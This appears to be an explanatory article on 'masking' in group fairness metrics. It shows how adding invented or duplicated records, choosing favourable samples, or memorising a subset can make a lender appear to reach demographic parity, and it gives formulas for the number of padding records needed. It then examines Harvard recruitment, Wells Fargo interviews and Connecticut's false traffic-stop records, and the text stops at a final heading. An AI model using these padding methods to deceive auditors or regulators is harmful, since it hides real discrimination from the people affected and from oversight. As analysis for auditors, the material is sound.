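# Masking in group fairness metrics: how added or selected records can produce parity without changing decisions

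## How group fairness metrics are computed and what masking means

A group fairness metric is a statistic that compares how a decision process treats two or more groups of people. For example, a bank can compare its loan approval rates for men and women, and an employer can compare the rates at which it invites younger and older candidates to interview. Regulators, companies and researchers use such comparisons to look for discrimination in decisions made by people or machine-learning models.

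Masking makes a group fairness metric appear satisfied while the disparity it should detect remains. One way to do this is to add, repeat or omit records in the data used to compute the metric, without changing any decisions. This can work because the metric compares group rates calculated from those records.

### Rates from a table of decisions

Group fairness metrics are computed from a table with one row per decision. Each row lists at least the person's group and the decision they received. Some tables also include the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid.

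The simplest quantity to compute from the table is the selection rate, the share of a group's records with a positive decision. Suppose a lender receives 400 applications from each of two groups, A and B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 200 | 100 |
| Refused | 200 | 300 |
| All applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |

Demographic parity holds when the selection rates are equal:

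P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

The vertical bar means "given", so the formula compares the probability of approval for a member of each group. Two numbers measure how far a table is from parity. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the selection rates, which is zero at parity. The disparate impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, which is 1 at parity. The lender's gap is 25 percentage points and its ratio is 0.5.

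A disparity can look larger by one of these measures than by the other. Approval rates of 95% and 70% also give a gap of 25 points, but their ratio is 0.74. Rates of 4% and 2% give the same ratio as the lender's, 0.5, but a gap of only 2 points.

When there are three or more groups, *Common fairness metrics*, a user guide for the open-source library Fairlearn, compares the highest selection rate with the lowest. In an example from the online tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics*, a model selects 22.6% of the men, 14.9% of the women and 10.8% of the non-binary applicants from an invented set of job applicants. The gap is 12 percentage points and the ratio is 0.48, and neither figure uses the women's rate. Someone who sees only one of these figures cannot tell which groups it compares or what their rates were.

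The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats a disparate impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection practice disproportionately disadvantages one group. The lender's ratio is 0.5. If group A's approvals stay at 200, the lender would have to approve 60 more real applicants from group B (160 in total) to reach 0.8, or 100 more (200 in total) to reach parity.

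The four-fifths rule comes from US federal employment law, where a low ratio is preliminary evidence of illegal discrimination, not proof. According to Fairlearn, the rule has no validity outside that setting, and even within it a ratio above 0.8 guarantees neither fairness nor legal safety. For a lender, 0.8 is only a convenient benchmark. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) restate the rule inaccurately in *Machine learning fairness notions*, a survey of the field, writing that US guidelines make a difference of more than 20% in the probability of acceptance illegal. If that difference is calculated by subtraction, an employer who hires 10% of one group and 5% of another would pass, although the ratio is 0.5.

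A gap also does not establish whether anyone discriminated, because demographic parity does not depend on who could repay. If the share of creditworthy applicants differs between the groups, a lender that approved exactly the applicants who would repay would fail the test. According to Fairlearn, parity makes more sense as a standard where the data misrepresent people's real qualifications, or where the difference between the groups results from injustice. The lender's 25-point gap may have an innocent explanation, but an auditor who never sees the gap will not know to ask for it.

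### Metrics that need the true outcome

Equal opportunity compares only the people who merited the positive decision. It requires the same true positive rate in each group, meaning the same share of qualified applicants selected:

P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

Equalized odds is stricter. It requires that equality and also the same false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants selected by mistake:

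P(selected | unqualified, group A) = P(selected | unqualified, group B)

A twelve-person hiring example from Makhlouf and colleagues shows how the metrics can disagree about a single table. Counted up, its rows come to this:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 1 | 3 |
| Qualified, rejected | 2 | 2 |
| Unqualified, selected | 1 | 1 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 1 | 1 |

The model selects two of the five women (40%) and four of the seven men (57%), so demographic parity fails. Equal opportunity fails by a wider margin, since the model selects one of the three qualified women (33%) and three of the five qualified men (60%). The false positive rate is one in two for both groups, but equalized odds also requires equal true positive rates, so it fails as well.

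Each metric counts some rows and ignores others. A more extreme table from the same survey has 3 women and 97 men. Two people in each group are qualified and one of the two gets the job, so equal opportunity is satisfied. The model also selects 94 of the 95 unqualified men but not the one unqualified woman. This makes the selection rates 98% for men and 33% for women, but equal opportunity is still satisfied because it is calculated only from qualified applicants.

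True outcomes are often missing or unreliable. A lender does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot directly compute either metric over all its applicants. Makhlouf and colleagues raise this problem for loans in particular. In hiring, the "true" label is often an earlier human judgment of the applicant, including any prejudice that influenced it. Demographic parity can be computed from the group and the decision alone. The lender's records contain both, so the lender example uses only that metric.

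### The reference population and the supplied sample

The auditee is the organisation whose decisions or model are under audit. The auditor is the party, such as a regulator, a hired firm or an academic, that computes the metric and judges whether the auditee meets it. In the example, the lender is the auditee and holds all 800 records.

Those 800 applicants and the decisions they received form the reference population, all the real people and decisions that an audited sample should represent. The 25-point gap describes this whole population, which the auditor may not be able to observe directly. Independent auditors typically cannot get the data a developer used to train or validate a model, according to *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023), so they have to estimate unfairness from a sample.

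An estimate from a random sample differs from the true value by chance, and the likely size of the error can be calculated. If the auditor draws 40 applicants at random from each group, the estimated gap will typically differ from the true 25-point gap by about 10 points. Fewer than one in a hundred such samples would show no gap or a gap in group B's favor. With 160 applicants from each group, the typical error falls to about 4 points. The tutorial's method uses the same reasoning in reverse to find how many records an auditor needs to test for a disparity. Estimates for small groups remain imprecise. When *Group Fairness Metrics* splits its invented applicants by test score, only 22 non-binary applicants have the top score, and changing one decision would move their selection rate by more than 4 points.

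Now suppose the lender chooses the 80 records instead of drawing them at random. It hands over 20 approvals and 20 refusals from each group, all of them genuine records. Both groups have a 50% approval rate in this sample, so the gap is zero and the ratio is 1, but the 300 refused applicants in group B still have no loans.

A bigger sample would not help. The lender could supply all 400 records from group A but only 200 from group B, choosing group B's 100 approvals and 100 of its 300 refusals. The result would again be exact parity, and the usual error calculation would make it look more reliable than before, because that calculation assumes random selection. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, that when selection bias makes data unrepresentative, comparisons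 between groups may be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the bias arose. In this example, the auditor would have to make those assumptions without knowing how the lender chose the records.

In Fairlearn's formal definition, a model satisfies demographic parity "under a distribution", that is, for a particular mix of people. The same lender can therefore satisfy the metric on one dataset and fail it on another without changing any decisions.

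### What "masking" means

"Masking" has several meanings in the literature. The oldest one relevant here is the use of data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections of data, to hide deliberate discrimination. Barocas, in *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, discusses a firm that infers customers' race from the music they like and then uses the inference to deny them loans. Anti-discrimination law often restricts access to information about race or forbids its explicit use, and the inference gets around both restrictions.

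*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an essay on US employment law, describes discrimination through data mining as almost always unintentional. Makhlouf and colleagues credit Barocas and Selbst with the term masking for the intentional kind, in which prejudiced decision makers conceal their aims. Their survey gives the example of an employer who hires men and women at equal rates but chooses carefully among the men and at random among the women. The women hired will tend to perform worse, and the employer can later point to their record. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) defines masking in the same way and recommends against group metrics where masking is likely, because prejudiced decision makers can game them more easily than measures that compare individuals.

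In that hiring example, the selection rates are equal, so an auditor with every record would compute the same parity as an auditor with a sample, but would still learn nothing about the motive. In the lender's case, by contrast, the full set of 800 records has a 25-point gap that is absent from the supplied sample.

More recently, Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026), in *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence*, call a policy "causally masked" when disparities in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

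The closest published precedent for "masking" as used here is a remark by Makhlouf and colleagues that a decision maker can get around most group metrics "by adding arbitrarily selected samples" until the required equality holds. In machine learning, a "sample" is often a single row of data, so the remark may well describe adding rows to a table. It could equally refer to real candidates picked at random, as in the survey's hiring example, and the survey does not work through a case of altered audit data. The remark is weak evidence that masking is an established technical term, so it is better treated as a working term for making a group fairness metric look satisfied while the disparity it should detect remains.

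Under this definition, masking does not require prejudice. The lender's gap might come from an old credit model that nobody had examined, and the lender might hide it only to avoid an inquiry. The gap is also easier to recover than a motive, since anyone who counts all 800 records will find the 25-point difference.

Two forms of masking are padding and the use of a favourable sample. Padding means adding records to the data on which the auditor computes the metric, whether those records are invented, duplicated, or real but don't belong there. A favourable sample is a subset of real records that someone chose, or kept after several tries, because it gives a better metric than the full data, as with the lender's 80 hand-picked records. Padding can produce the same parity with all 800 original records still in the file.

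## How added records change the metric

Padding a group with refusals lowers its selection rate because the group gains members but no approvals. Each added approval raises both numbers by one, so the rate rises. The lender can therefore close its 25-point gap by adding refusals to group A, which has the higher approval rate, or approvals to group B.

### How many records padding takes

Let a be the number of approvals in group A and n_A its number of records, so its selection rate is r_A = a/n_A. The same quantities for group B are b, n_B and r_B. The lender wants to report a target disparate impact ratio, t, which is 0.8 for the four-fifths rule or 1 for parity.

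After the lender adds k refusals to group A, that group's rate is a/(n_A + k). Group B's rate is still r_B, so the ratio is r_B·(n_A + k)/a. Setting this equal to t and solving for k gives:

k = t·a/r_B − n_A

With the lender's figures, raising the ratio to 0.8 requires adding 0.8 × 200/0.25 − 400 = 240 refusals. Reaching parity requires adding 200/0.25 − 400 = 400 refusals.

If the lender instead adds m approvals to group B, that group's rate becomes (b + m)/(n_B + m). This has to equal t·r_A, which gives:

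m = (t·r_A·n_B − b)/(1 − t·r_A)

A ratio of 0.8 now takes (160 − 100)/0.6 = 100 added approvals, and parity takes (200 − 100)/0.5 = 200.

| | Original table | 240 refusals added to A | 400 refusals added to A | 100 approvals added to B | 200 approvals added to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: approvals / records | 200 / 400 | 200 / 640 | 200 / 800 | 200 / 400 | 200 / 400 |
| Group A: selection rate | 50% | 31.25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
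| Group B: approvals / records | 100 / 400 | 100 / 400 | 100 / 400 | 200 / 500 | 300 / 600 |
| Group B: selection rate | 25% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Real group A applicants with loans | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Real group B applicants with loans | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The lender could reach the same ratios by approving 60 or 100 more real applicants from group B, instead of inventing 100 or 200 approvals. It needs fewer real approvals because each one replaces a refusal without enlarging the group. But inventing records costs almost nothing and doesn't put the lender's money at risk, as real loans would.

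Adding refusals to group A, which has the higher selection rate, or approvals to group B can produce parity. Which method requires fewer records depends on how common approvals are. With 400 people in each group and selection rates of 4% and 2%, parity takes 400 added refusals or nine added approvals. With rates of 95% and 70%, it takes 143 refusals or 2,000 approvals. For groups of equal size, adding refusals requires fewer records when the two rates add up to more than 100%. If group A's rate is already 100%, no number of added approvals can raise group B's rate to match it.

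*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that demographic parity holds exactly when each group's share of the positive decisions equals its share of the population, which also explains why both routes work. Group B makes up half of the lender's applicants but receives a third of the approvals. Adding 400 refusals in group A reduces group B to a third of the records, which matches its share of the approvals. Adding 200 approvals in group B instead raises both shares to 60%. Padding relies on the proof's assumption that the size of the population is the number of records.

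### Why the metric gives no sign of padding

Demographic parity is calculated from four counts, a, n_A, b and n_B, which don't show where any row came from. Another lender might receive 800 genuine applications from group A and approve 200, and approve 100 of 400 from group B. Its four counts would be identical to those of the lender that added 400 refusals, so no formula or statistical test that uses only these counts can distinguish the two lenders.

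Rerunning the decisions may not reveal the added records either. Suppose the lender uses a model and invents 400 group A applicants with incomes so low that the model refuses them all. An auditor who fed every row back into the model would reproduce every decision in the table, because the model did produce those decisions, including the refusals of the invented applicants.

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) call this kind of manipulation a data forging attack in *OATH*, their proposal for cryptographic fairness audits. A dishonest provider builds an "easy" dataset on which its model meets the fairness requirement, even though it fails on real clients' data. They describe this as a problem for audits that examine only how a provider trained its model, and they consider such attacks very hard to detect even for an auditor who can inspect the model.

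### Metrics that need more information

Other group metrics also compare rates, so the same formulas apply to them with different counts. But an added row affects a metric only if the metric uses that row, which may require the row to include more than a group and a decision. Makhlouf and colleagues write each metric as a ratio of counts, which makes these requirements easy to see. The metrics they list include predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates, and predictive parity, which requires that the same share of selected people be qualified in each group.

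| Metric | Records it uses | What an added record must carry |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | Group, decision |
| Equal opportunity | Qualified people | Group, decision, true outcome "qualified" |
| Predictive equality | Unqualified people | Group, decision, true outcome "unqualified" |
| Equalized odds | Qualified and unqualified people, separately | Group, decision, either true outcome |
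| Predictive parity | Selected people | Group, positive decision, true outcome |
| Parity within strata | People in each stratum | Group, decision, the traits that define the stratum |

To see the effect of true outcomes, suppose half of each group's applicants are creditworthy and the lender's decisions break down as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy, approved | 160 | 80 |
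| Creditworthy, refused | 40 | 120 |
| Not creditworthy, approved | 40 | 20 |
| Not creditworthy, refused | 160 | 180 |

The true positive rates are 80% and 40%, and the false positive rates are 20% and 10%. If the lender adds 400 refusals to group A and marks them all "not creditworthy", it achieves demographic parity, but the true positive rates stay at 80% and 40%. An auditor who also checked equal opportunity would still find a 40-point gap.

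Now suppose the lender marks 200 of the added refusals "creditworthy" and 200 "not creditworthy". Group A's true positive rate falls to 160/400, or 40%, and its false positive rate to 40/400, or 10%. Both match group B's, so equalized odds holds. Each of group A's four counts is now exactly twice group B's, so the data satisfy every metric in the list that uses only decisions and true outcomes. Checking several metrics therefore stops careless padding, but someone who can choose the true outcomes freely can satisfy all of these metrics with the same 400 rows.

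The need for true outcomes is still an obstacle in practice, because the lender would have to explain how it knew that 200 people it had refused would have repaid. Demographic parity doesn't use true outcomes, so it requires no such explanation. Makhlouf and colleagues similarly conclude that their own kind of masking, careless selection from one group, can defeat several fairness metrics but is particularly easy with demographic parity.

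Parity within strata, which they call conditional statistical parity, compares only people who are alike in some legitimate respect, called a stratum. For every value e of the chosen traits, it requires:

P(selected | traits e, group A) = P(selected | traits e, group B)

In their hiring example, four applicants have the same education level and two years' experience. The model selects both men but only one of the two women. Adding two rejected men would lower the men's rate to 50% and equalise the stratum, but only if they had the same education and experience. Adding selected women could never raise the women's rate to the men's 100%.

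Stratifying the data makes each added row harder to create, because the row needs a believable set of traits. It does not necessarily increase the number of rows needed, since a small stratum may need only a few. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that a decision maker could game the result by choosing which traits to use, and they recommend leaving that choice to domain experts or legal officers.

### Gaming a metric with a fixed population

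Group averages can also change while the list of people stays the same. In *When Can Memorization Improve Fairness?*, Pepin, Igel and Selvan (2024) study a classifier that predicts perfectly for a chosen "memorised" part of the population and behaves as before for everyone else. They ask how large that part must be to eliminate the gap between two groups.

Their theorem covers any number of possible predictions. For a yes-or-no decision, it comes down to a weighted average for each group:

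selection rate = w·y + (1 − w)·φ

Here w is the memorised share of the group, y is the share of those memorised people who merit a positive decision, and φ is the selection rate among the rest. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' averages.

Suppose the lender's model memorises and approves a third of group B, all of them creditworthy, and still approves 25% of the others. Group B's approval rate becomes 1/3 + 2/3 × 25% = 50%, which is parity. Memorising a sixth of all applicants is enough to hide the gap, while the remaining two-thirds of group B have the same chance of approval as before. Pepin and colleagues call this gaming the metric, because a modest improvement for everyone and an extreme one for a few can produce the same average. They cite experiments in which models memorised much more of their training data when trained under an equal opportunity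 constraint, which suggests that ordinary training can produce the effect without anyone intending it.

They also give bounds on the memorised share, partly to help an organisation that buys a model judge how easily a contractor could game a parity requirement. The first is a share that is always enough to produce parity. For the lender, it is a quarter of all applicants, more than the sixth that the example needs. The second is a share below which parity is impossible. It depends on the prediction for which the disadvantaged group falls behind the least. For demographic parity, this bound is never above zero, and so never rules parity out, because a group that gets fewer approvals must get more refusals. The corresponding bound for equal opportunity can rule out parity only where the original model is more accurate for one group on every true label. All of these results treat the selection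 rate among the remaining people as fixed, although the choice of whom to memorise can change it.

Padding has the same weighted-average form. When the lender adds 400 refusals to group A, the added rows make up half of the group and have a selection rate of zero, so the group's rate falls from 50% to 25%. This supports the point that a group average can hide a subset with extreme results. The bounds on memorisation do not apply to padding, because memorisation changes decisions for real people, has to get those decisions right, and cannot cover more than the whole population, while invented rows have none of these limits. Pepin and colleagues find that memorisation can remove an equalized odds gap completely "only in very specific situations", but the lender removed its gap with 400 rows whose outcomes it chose for that purpose.

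### Invented records and duplicates

The simplest way to pad a dataset is to invent people or events, as with the false records in Connecticut's data on police traffic stops. An invented record can have whatever values are needed to produce parity. But because it doesn't correspond to a real person or event, an auditor may find it by trying to contact a sample of the applicants or by comparing the dataset with another set of records.

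Duplicates pass some of those checks because they refer to real people. The lender could list each of group B's 100 approvals three times. Group B would then show 300 approvals in 600 records, a rate of 50%, and an auditor who called anyone on the list would reach a real customer with a real loan. Each copy also has the original's income, credit history and any recorded outcome, so the lender does not have to invent plausible values.

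Duplicates are easy to find if each row has a reliable personal identifier, but impossible to find in a table that lists only group and decision, because hundreds of rows are identical anyway. It can also be unclear whether a repeated row is an error. One person may apply for a loan three times or see the same advert many times, and a count of applications or advert impressions should include every repetition. The auditor has to decide whether the metric counts events or people before treating the repetitions as padding.

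Leaving out 200 of group B's refusals, as in the earlier favourable sample, raises the group's rate to the same 50%.

### Real applicants with no chance of selection

The lender could also reach parity by adding real applicants to group A. It might advertise heavily to members of the group who have poor credit, encourage them to apply, and then refuse them. All of the added records would be accurate. The lender could still reach parity if it approved some of the newcomers. If it approved 10% of them, it would need 667 new applicants, compared with 400 if it refused them all.

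Harvard's undergraduate admissions show how this can happen on a large scale, though not that anyone planned it. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Recruit to Reject?*, used documents from a lawsuit that accused the university of discriminating against Asian American applicants. Harvard buys the names of students who have taken standardised tests and writes to those above certain scores, with lower cut-offs for African American and Hispanic students. African Americans made up 6.4% of applicants for the Class of 2008 and 10.1% for the Class of 2012, but their share of admitted students did not change. (A class takes its name from its expected graduation year.)

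Most of the growth came from students with low scores. Between the Classes of 2009 and 2013, the number of African American applicants who scored below 550 out of 800 on the math section of the SAT, a college admissions test, rose from about 300 to nearly 800. Harvard admits almost nobody with scores in that range. In the Classes of 2014 to 2019, it admitted only about two of the 5,921 African American applicants in the bottom tenth on its index of grades and test scores, leaving aside athletes, children of alumni and other applicants with special status.

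African Americans had the higher admission rate, so these applicants had the same effect as refusals added to the lender's group A.

| | Class of 2009 | Class of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| African American admission rate | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Asian American admission rate | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Ratio of the lower rate to the higher | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Relative chance of admission, African American to Asian American, with SAT mathematics above 740 | 4.46 | 4.65 |

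The large difference between the groups' overall admission rates almost disappeared, but among the highest scorers the difference was as large as before. An auditor with Harvard's complete list of applicants would see the same convergence in overall rates, since no row was false or missing. The auditor would have to compare applicants within score bands to find the remaining difference.

The figures come from Harvard's own records, but the reason for the recruiting is in dispute. Arcidiacono was an expert witness for the group that sued Harvard, and Kinsler was a consultant to it, although the group did not fund the study. Arcidiacono and colleagues found no documents showing which score cut-offs Harvard used when the growth began. Natasha Warikoo, a Harvard education professor, told The Harvard Crimson (2019) that she was not convinced the university was trying to bring the groups' admission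 rates together. She thought it had lowered the cut-off to attract more African American applicants and to allow for known problems with the SAT. A Harvard spokesperson told the newspaper that the university had bought the names of over 80% of the college's minority students, so the letters also reached many students who were admitted. The comparison of top scorers does not prove discrimination, because it holds only one test score constant and Harvard also weighs essays, activities and recommendations.

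US employment guidelines partly account for unusual applicant pools. The EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, accepts that a ratio below four-fifths may not show adverse impact if special recruiting has made a minority or female pool "atypical of the normal pool of applicants from that group". This protects an employer whose outreach brings in many weaker candidates from the disadvantaged group. Conversely, a ratio above four-fifths may still show adverse impact if the employer has disproportionately discouraged one group from applying. The guidelines do not explicitly address an employer that improves its ratio by attracting applicants from the favoured group who have no realistic chance of selection. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008) also does not treat recruitment as a selection procedure, so the four-fifths comparison does not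 cover it.

The best-known allegation of this kind in hiring concerns the US bank Wells Fargo, which required a diverse set of candidates for certain open jobs. According to a lawsuit described by HR Dive, managers met the rule by interviewing unqualified people, or by interviewing people for jobs that already had a chosen candidate. Courthouse News' *Judge approves $100M borrowers fund, $85M settlement in Wells Fargo diversity quota scandal* recounts a 2022 New York Times report that the bank was interviewing women and people of colour for jobs paying over $100,000 with no intention of hiring them.

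A rule about who gets an interview counts candidates and compares no rates, so it is not a fairness metric in the sense used so far. But sham interviews would change some rates, and not all in the same direction. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a bank. It interviews 20 men and hires four, and interviews ten women and hires two. Managers then interview ten more women for jobs that already have a chosen candidate. The share of applicants who get an interview is now 20% for both sexes, up from 10% for women. But the share of interviewed women who get a job falls from 20% to 10%, half the men's rate. The share of all applicants who are hired stays at 2% for women and 4% for men. The bank has hired the same people as before, but an auditor would see parity at the interview stage and a new disparity at the hiring stage.

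No court decided whether the Wells Fargo interviews were shams. The plaintiffs were shareholders, who said the bank had misrepresented its diversity hiring between February 2021 and June 2022. The bank said the claims had no merit, according to Muccigrosso's *Wells Fargo moves to settle DEI lawsuit over claims it held phony job interviews*. In May 2026 a federal judge approved an $85 million settlement in which the bank admitted no liability, leaving roughly $59 million for shareholders after legal and other costs, as Banking Dive reported. That month the judge also approved a $110 million settlement of a related case about hiring and lending. According to Bloomberg Government's *Wells Fargo's $110 Million Discrimination Settlement is Approved* (2026), $100 million goes into a fund to help people on low and moderate incomes with mortgages, and the other $10 million is an insurance payment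 to the bank. Neither settlement, as reported, sets aside money for the people interviewed.

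## False traffic records in Connecticut and the measurement of racial profiling

Connecticut's state police submitted tens of thousands of traffic tickets to a racial profiling database that researchers could not find in court records. These tickets listed white drivers too often, so the database understated the share of tickets that went to minority drivers. The false information went only into databases, and no driver received a fake ticket. A later investigation found no evidence that anyone had set out to distort the racial figures. The case shows that added records can change a group comparison even when nobody adds them for that purpose.

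### Two records of each ticket

Connecticut's Alvin W. Penn Act bars police from stopping or searching people because of characteristics such as race, ethnicity or gender. It also requires officers to record those characteristics at every traffic stop, according to CT Examiner's *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024). The Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project, a state-funded research team, analyses the records for signs of bias.

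A stop that ends in a ticket should also leave a record in the court system's Centralized Infractions Bureau. For years, many troopers wrote tickets by hand and reported the profiling data separately. Governor Ned Lamont later called the old data-entry system "jerry-rigged".

The state police supplied the data used to audit them, but unlike the lender in the earlier examples, they did not hold the only copy. A researcher with the court's records could check whether a ticket in the profiling database had ever existed.

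Nobody made that check on a large scale until a smaller scandal became public. In 2018, state police leaders learned that four troopers had falsified records to look more productive to their supervisors, according to Connecticut Public's *Investigation finds ‘significant failures’ by CT State Police regarding racial profiling data*. CT Mirror reported that the four had invented hundreds of tickets to try to get better assignments, pay increases, promotions and specialty vehicles. Two were suspended, one for ten days and the other for two, and the other two troopers retired. An internal review at the time pointed to wider problems with the data, but leaders did not address them. After Hearst Connecticut Media reported on the four troopers, the Profiling Prohibition Project audited the whole force.

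### What the audit found

The audit, published in June 2023, covered more than 800,000 infractions (minor offences that lead to a ticket) submitted by 1,301 troopers between 2014 and 2021. The researchers compared the profiling database with the court's records. They called a ticket "overreported" if it appeared only in the profiling database and "underreported" if it appeared only in the court's records.

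Connecticut Public (2023) reported that the auditors had "a high level of confidence" that at least 25,966 records were false. That is about 3% of the infractions reviewed. Under broader criteria, the number could be as high as 58,553, or about 7%. The audit found significant discrepancies in the records of 311 troopers, then narrowed the list to the 130 with the most serious ones. It also attributed more than 7,400 false records to constables, but these probably had little effect on the annual analysis, because constables account for less than 5% of the stops that the state police report.

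Overreported tickets were more likely to involve white, non-Hispanic drivers, while underreported tickets were more likely to involve Black or Hispanic drivers. Both errors lowered the share of Black and Hispanic drivers in the records, the first through the effect of padding and the second through the effect of leaving out unfavourable records.

Ken Barone, who co-wrote the audit, later complained that the public debate had focused on the 26,000 unmatched tickets. He told Connecticut Public (2024) that the audit had identified a total of 110,000 unreliable records. These included 52,000 duplicates, which made one stop look like two, three or four, and 38,000 records with more than seven errors each. The three categories add up to 116,000, so some records may belong to more than one. The Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project's *CTRP3 Publications* lists a supplemental report on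 the audit, so the June 2023 totals may not be the project's final count.

An unmatched ticket can come from a real stop. Investigators found that one officer had entered verbal warnings as infractions to appear more productive. He had stopped those drivers, but the courts had no tickets to record. Comparison with court records also cannot expose a stop that a trooper invented and recorded as a verbal warning, because verbal warnings produce no ticket.

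### How far the racial shares could have moved

The audit's totals allow a rough estimate of how much the added tickets could have changed the measured disparity, but not a calculation of the actual change. To calculate that, an analyst would need the drivers' race in the genuine, false and missing records, and would have to rerun the project's tests on corrected data.

Suppose, for illustration, that Black and Hispanic drivers received 30% of the genuine tickets, and that every unmatched ticket was invented and listed a white driver. The second assumption exaggerates the effect, since the audit found only that unmatched tickets were more likely to list white drivers.

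| | Invented tickets as a share of all tickets in the database | Black and Hispanic drivers' share of tickets in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine tickets only | 0% | 30% |
| Audit's lower estimate | 3% | 29% |
| Audit's higher estimate | 7% | 28% |
| One trooper with a fifth of tickets invented | 20% | 24% |

The added tickets would therefore have moved the share by at most about two points across the whole force and all the years. The effect on an analysis of all stops would probably be smaller, because many stops end without a ticket.

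The effect could be much larger for an individual trooper. According to Government Technology's *Critics Question Quality of Connecticut Ticket Data Probe* (2024), each of the 130 most seriously flagged officers had, in at least one year, logged more than eight potentially false tickets, which made up more than 20% of the tickets they logged that year. A supervisor who used the database to check one of these officers' stops for bias could have gotten seriously distorted results.

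Missing tickets would add to the shift. If troopers reported every other ticket but failed to report a tenth of those they gave to Black and Hispanic drivers, a true share of 30% would appear as about 28%, even without any invented tickets. Duplicates would matter only if their racial mix differed from that of the other records, and it is unclear from Barone's remarks whether it did.

The errors could also distort comparisons between years. The discrepancies peaked in 2014, and the State of Connecticut's *Governor Lamont Commissions Independent Review of Falsified Reporting of Traffic Records* (2023) noted that the number of erroneous records fell each year, although some troopers still had many in 2021. As false entries for white drivers disappear, the share of Black and Hispanic drivers in the database rises even if troopers stop the same people. An analyst who did not know about the errors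 could mistake this rise for an increase in profiling.

### The dispute over intent

The audit did not examine why the records were wrong. In July 2023 Lamont gave that task to Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor working at the law firm Finn Dixon & Herling. In a report released about six months later, her team concluded that intentional falsification was "far more limited" than the audit had suggested.

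Of the 130 flagged officers, 81 were still working and 49 had retired. Daly's team judged that 74 of the active officers and 32 of the retired ones were unlikely to have falsified records knowingly. It concluded that the other seven active officers (six troopers and a constable) might have done so, and that internal affairs should investigate them. It could not reach a conclusion about 14 of the retired troopers.

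The report attributed most of the discrepancies to carelessness, poor training and supervision, mistakes by dispatchers, and faulty terminals and ticket printers. The audit data linked 224 infractions missing from the profiling database to the badge number of Andrew Matthews, a former trooper who heads the state police union. Matthews said he had driven an old vehicle without electronic reporting equipment, written many tickets by hand and passed the details to dispatchers, who might not have entered them.

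Daly's team relied on a state police review of the flagged officers' tickets rather than analysing all of them itself. The police went through the tickets one by one and looked for other records that could explain the mismatches. They "reconciled" 89 of the 130 officers, could not reconcile 29, and were still reviewing the remaining 12, all retired, when the report came out. Daly's team considered 106 officers unlikely to have falsified records knowingly, so at least 17 of those officers had records the police had not reconciled.

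Reconciliation could also leave some tickets unexplained, because the police only had to bring an officer's unexplained tickets below the audit's threshold. An officer met the threshold only if more than 20% of a year's tickets were suspect, so one who logged 500 could have 100 unexplained tickets and still fall below it. The investigation therefore gives a better idea of how many officers acted deliberately, but not a corrected count of false records.

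Daly's team reported that it had vetted the process, partly by interviewing ten of the troopers, and found that the police had carried it out in good faith. After the report came out, critics objected that the state police had in effect investigated themselves. Stanley Twardy, another former federal prosecutor, said the arrangement could count as independent if a firewall separated the analysts from the officers under review, but that a third party would have been more independent.

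The gap in the evidence from retired troopers is harder to dismiss. They did not have to cooperate, and only three spoke to Daly's team. At least 19 of the 40 officers with the most potentially false records had retired, including the top four.

The police union called the audit "rushed" and "sloppy" and said it had done lasting damage to troopers' reputations. Barone answered that the state police had several months to comment before publication but did not examine the data closely until about a month after it. The ACLU of Connecticut (2024), a civil liberties group that had campaigned for the profiling law, said that reading the investigation closely had only reinforced its concerns.

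Daly's team found no evidence that any officer had tried to skew the racial data or conceal racial profiling. But it did not investigate whether officers had deliberately failed to report stops. An officer could hide a pattern of stopping Black drivers by leaving out some of those stops, without inventing any stops of white drivers. The finding is therefore stronger evidence about false entries than about unreported stops.

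The state police then investigated 13 troopers and three constables. By June 2024 they had finished and were reviewing the results, according to *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data*, a statement from Connecticut's DESPP, the department that oversees the force.

### Distortion without a plan to hide anything

The four troopers caught in 2018 invented tickets to raise their ticket counts, but false tickets can also distort a fairness measure. The profiling database requires a race for each driver, so a trooper who invents a ticket must also make up the driver's race. If troopers enter "white" more often for invented drivers than for real ones, they raise the white share of the records.

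Carelessness or a wish to look productive would not by itself explain why the false entries disproportionately listed drivers as white. If errors had nothing to do with race, the unmatched tickets should have had roughly the same racial mix as the others. Troopers who invented drivers may have chosen "white" out of habit or because they thought it would attract less attention. Alternatively, data-entry problems may have been worse in places where more of the drivers were white. That could explain the overreported tickets, but not why the missing tickets were disproportionately for Black and Hispanic drivers, unless different places had different kinds of problem. The finding that most officers probably made honest mistakes does not explain why the errors differed by race.

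The Connecticut case is also weaker evidence of masking than the lender example, in which padding brought approval rates to exact parity. The false records made the racial figures look more favourable to the police, but the audit's totals do not show that they changed a test result from fail to pass.

Repairing the data still requires knowing why each record is wrong. An analyst should delete the record of a stop that never happened. If an officer gave a verbal warning but entered it as a ticket, the stop was real. Deleting that record would create a new gap in the database, so the analyst should keep it and correct the outcome.

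## Repeated advert impressions and Meta's housing settlement

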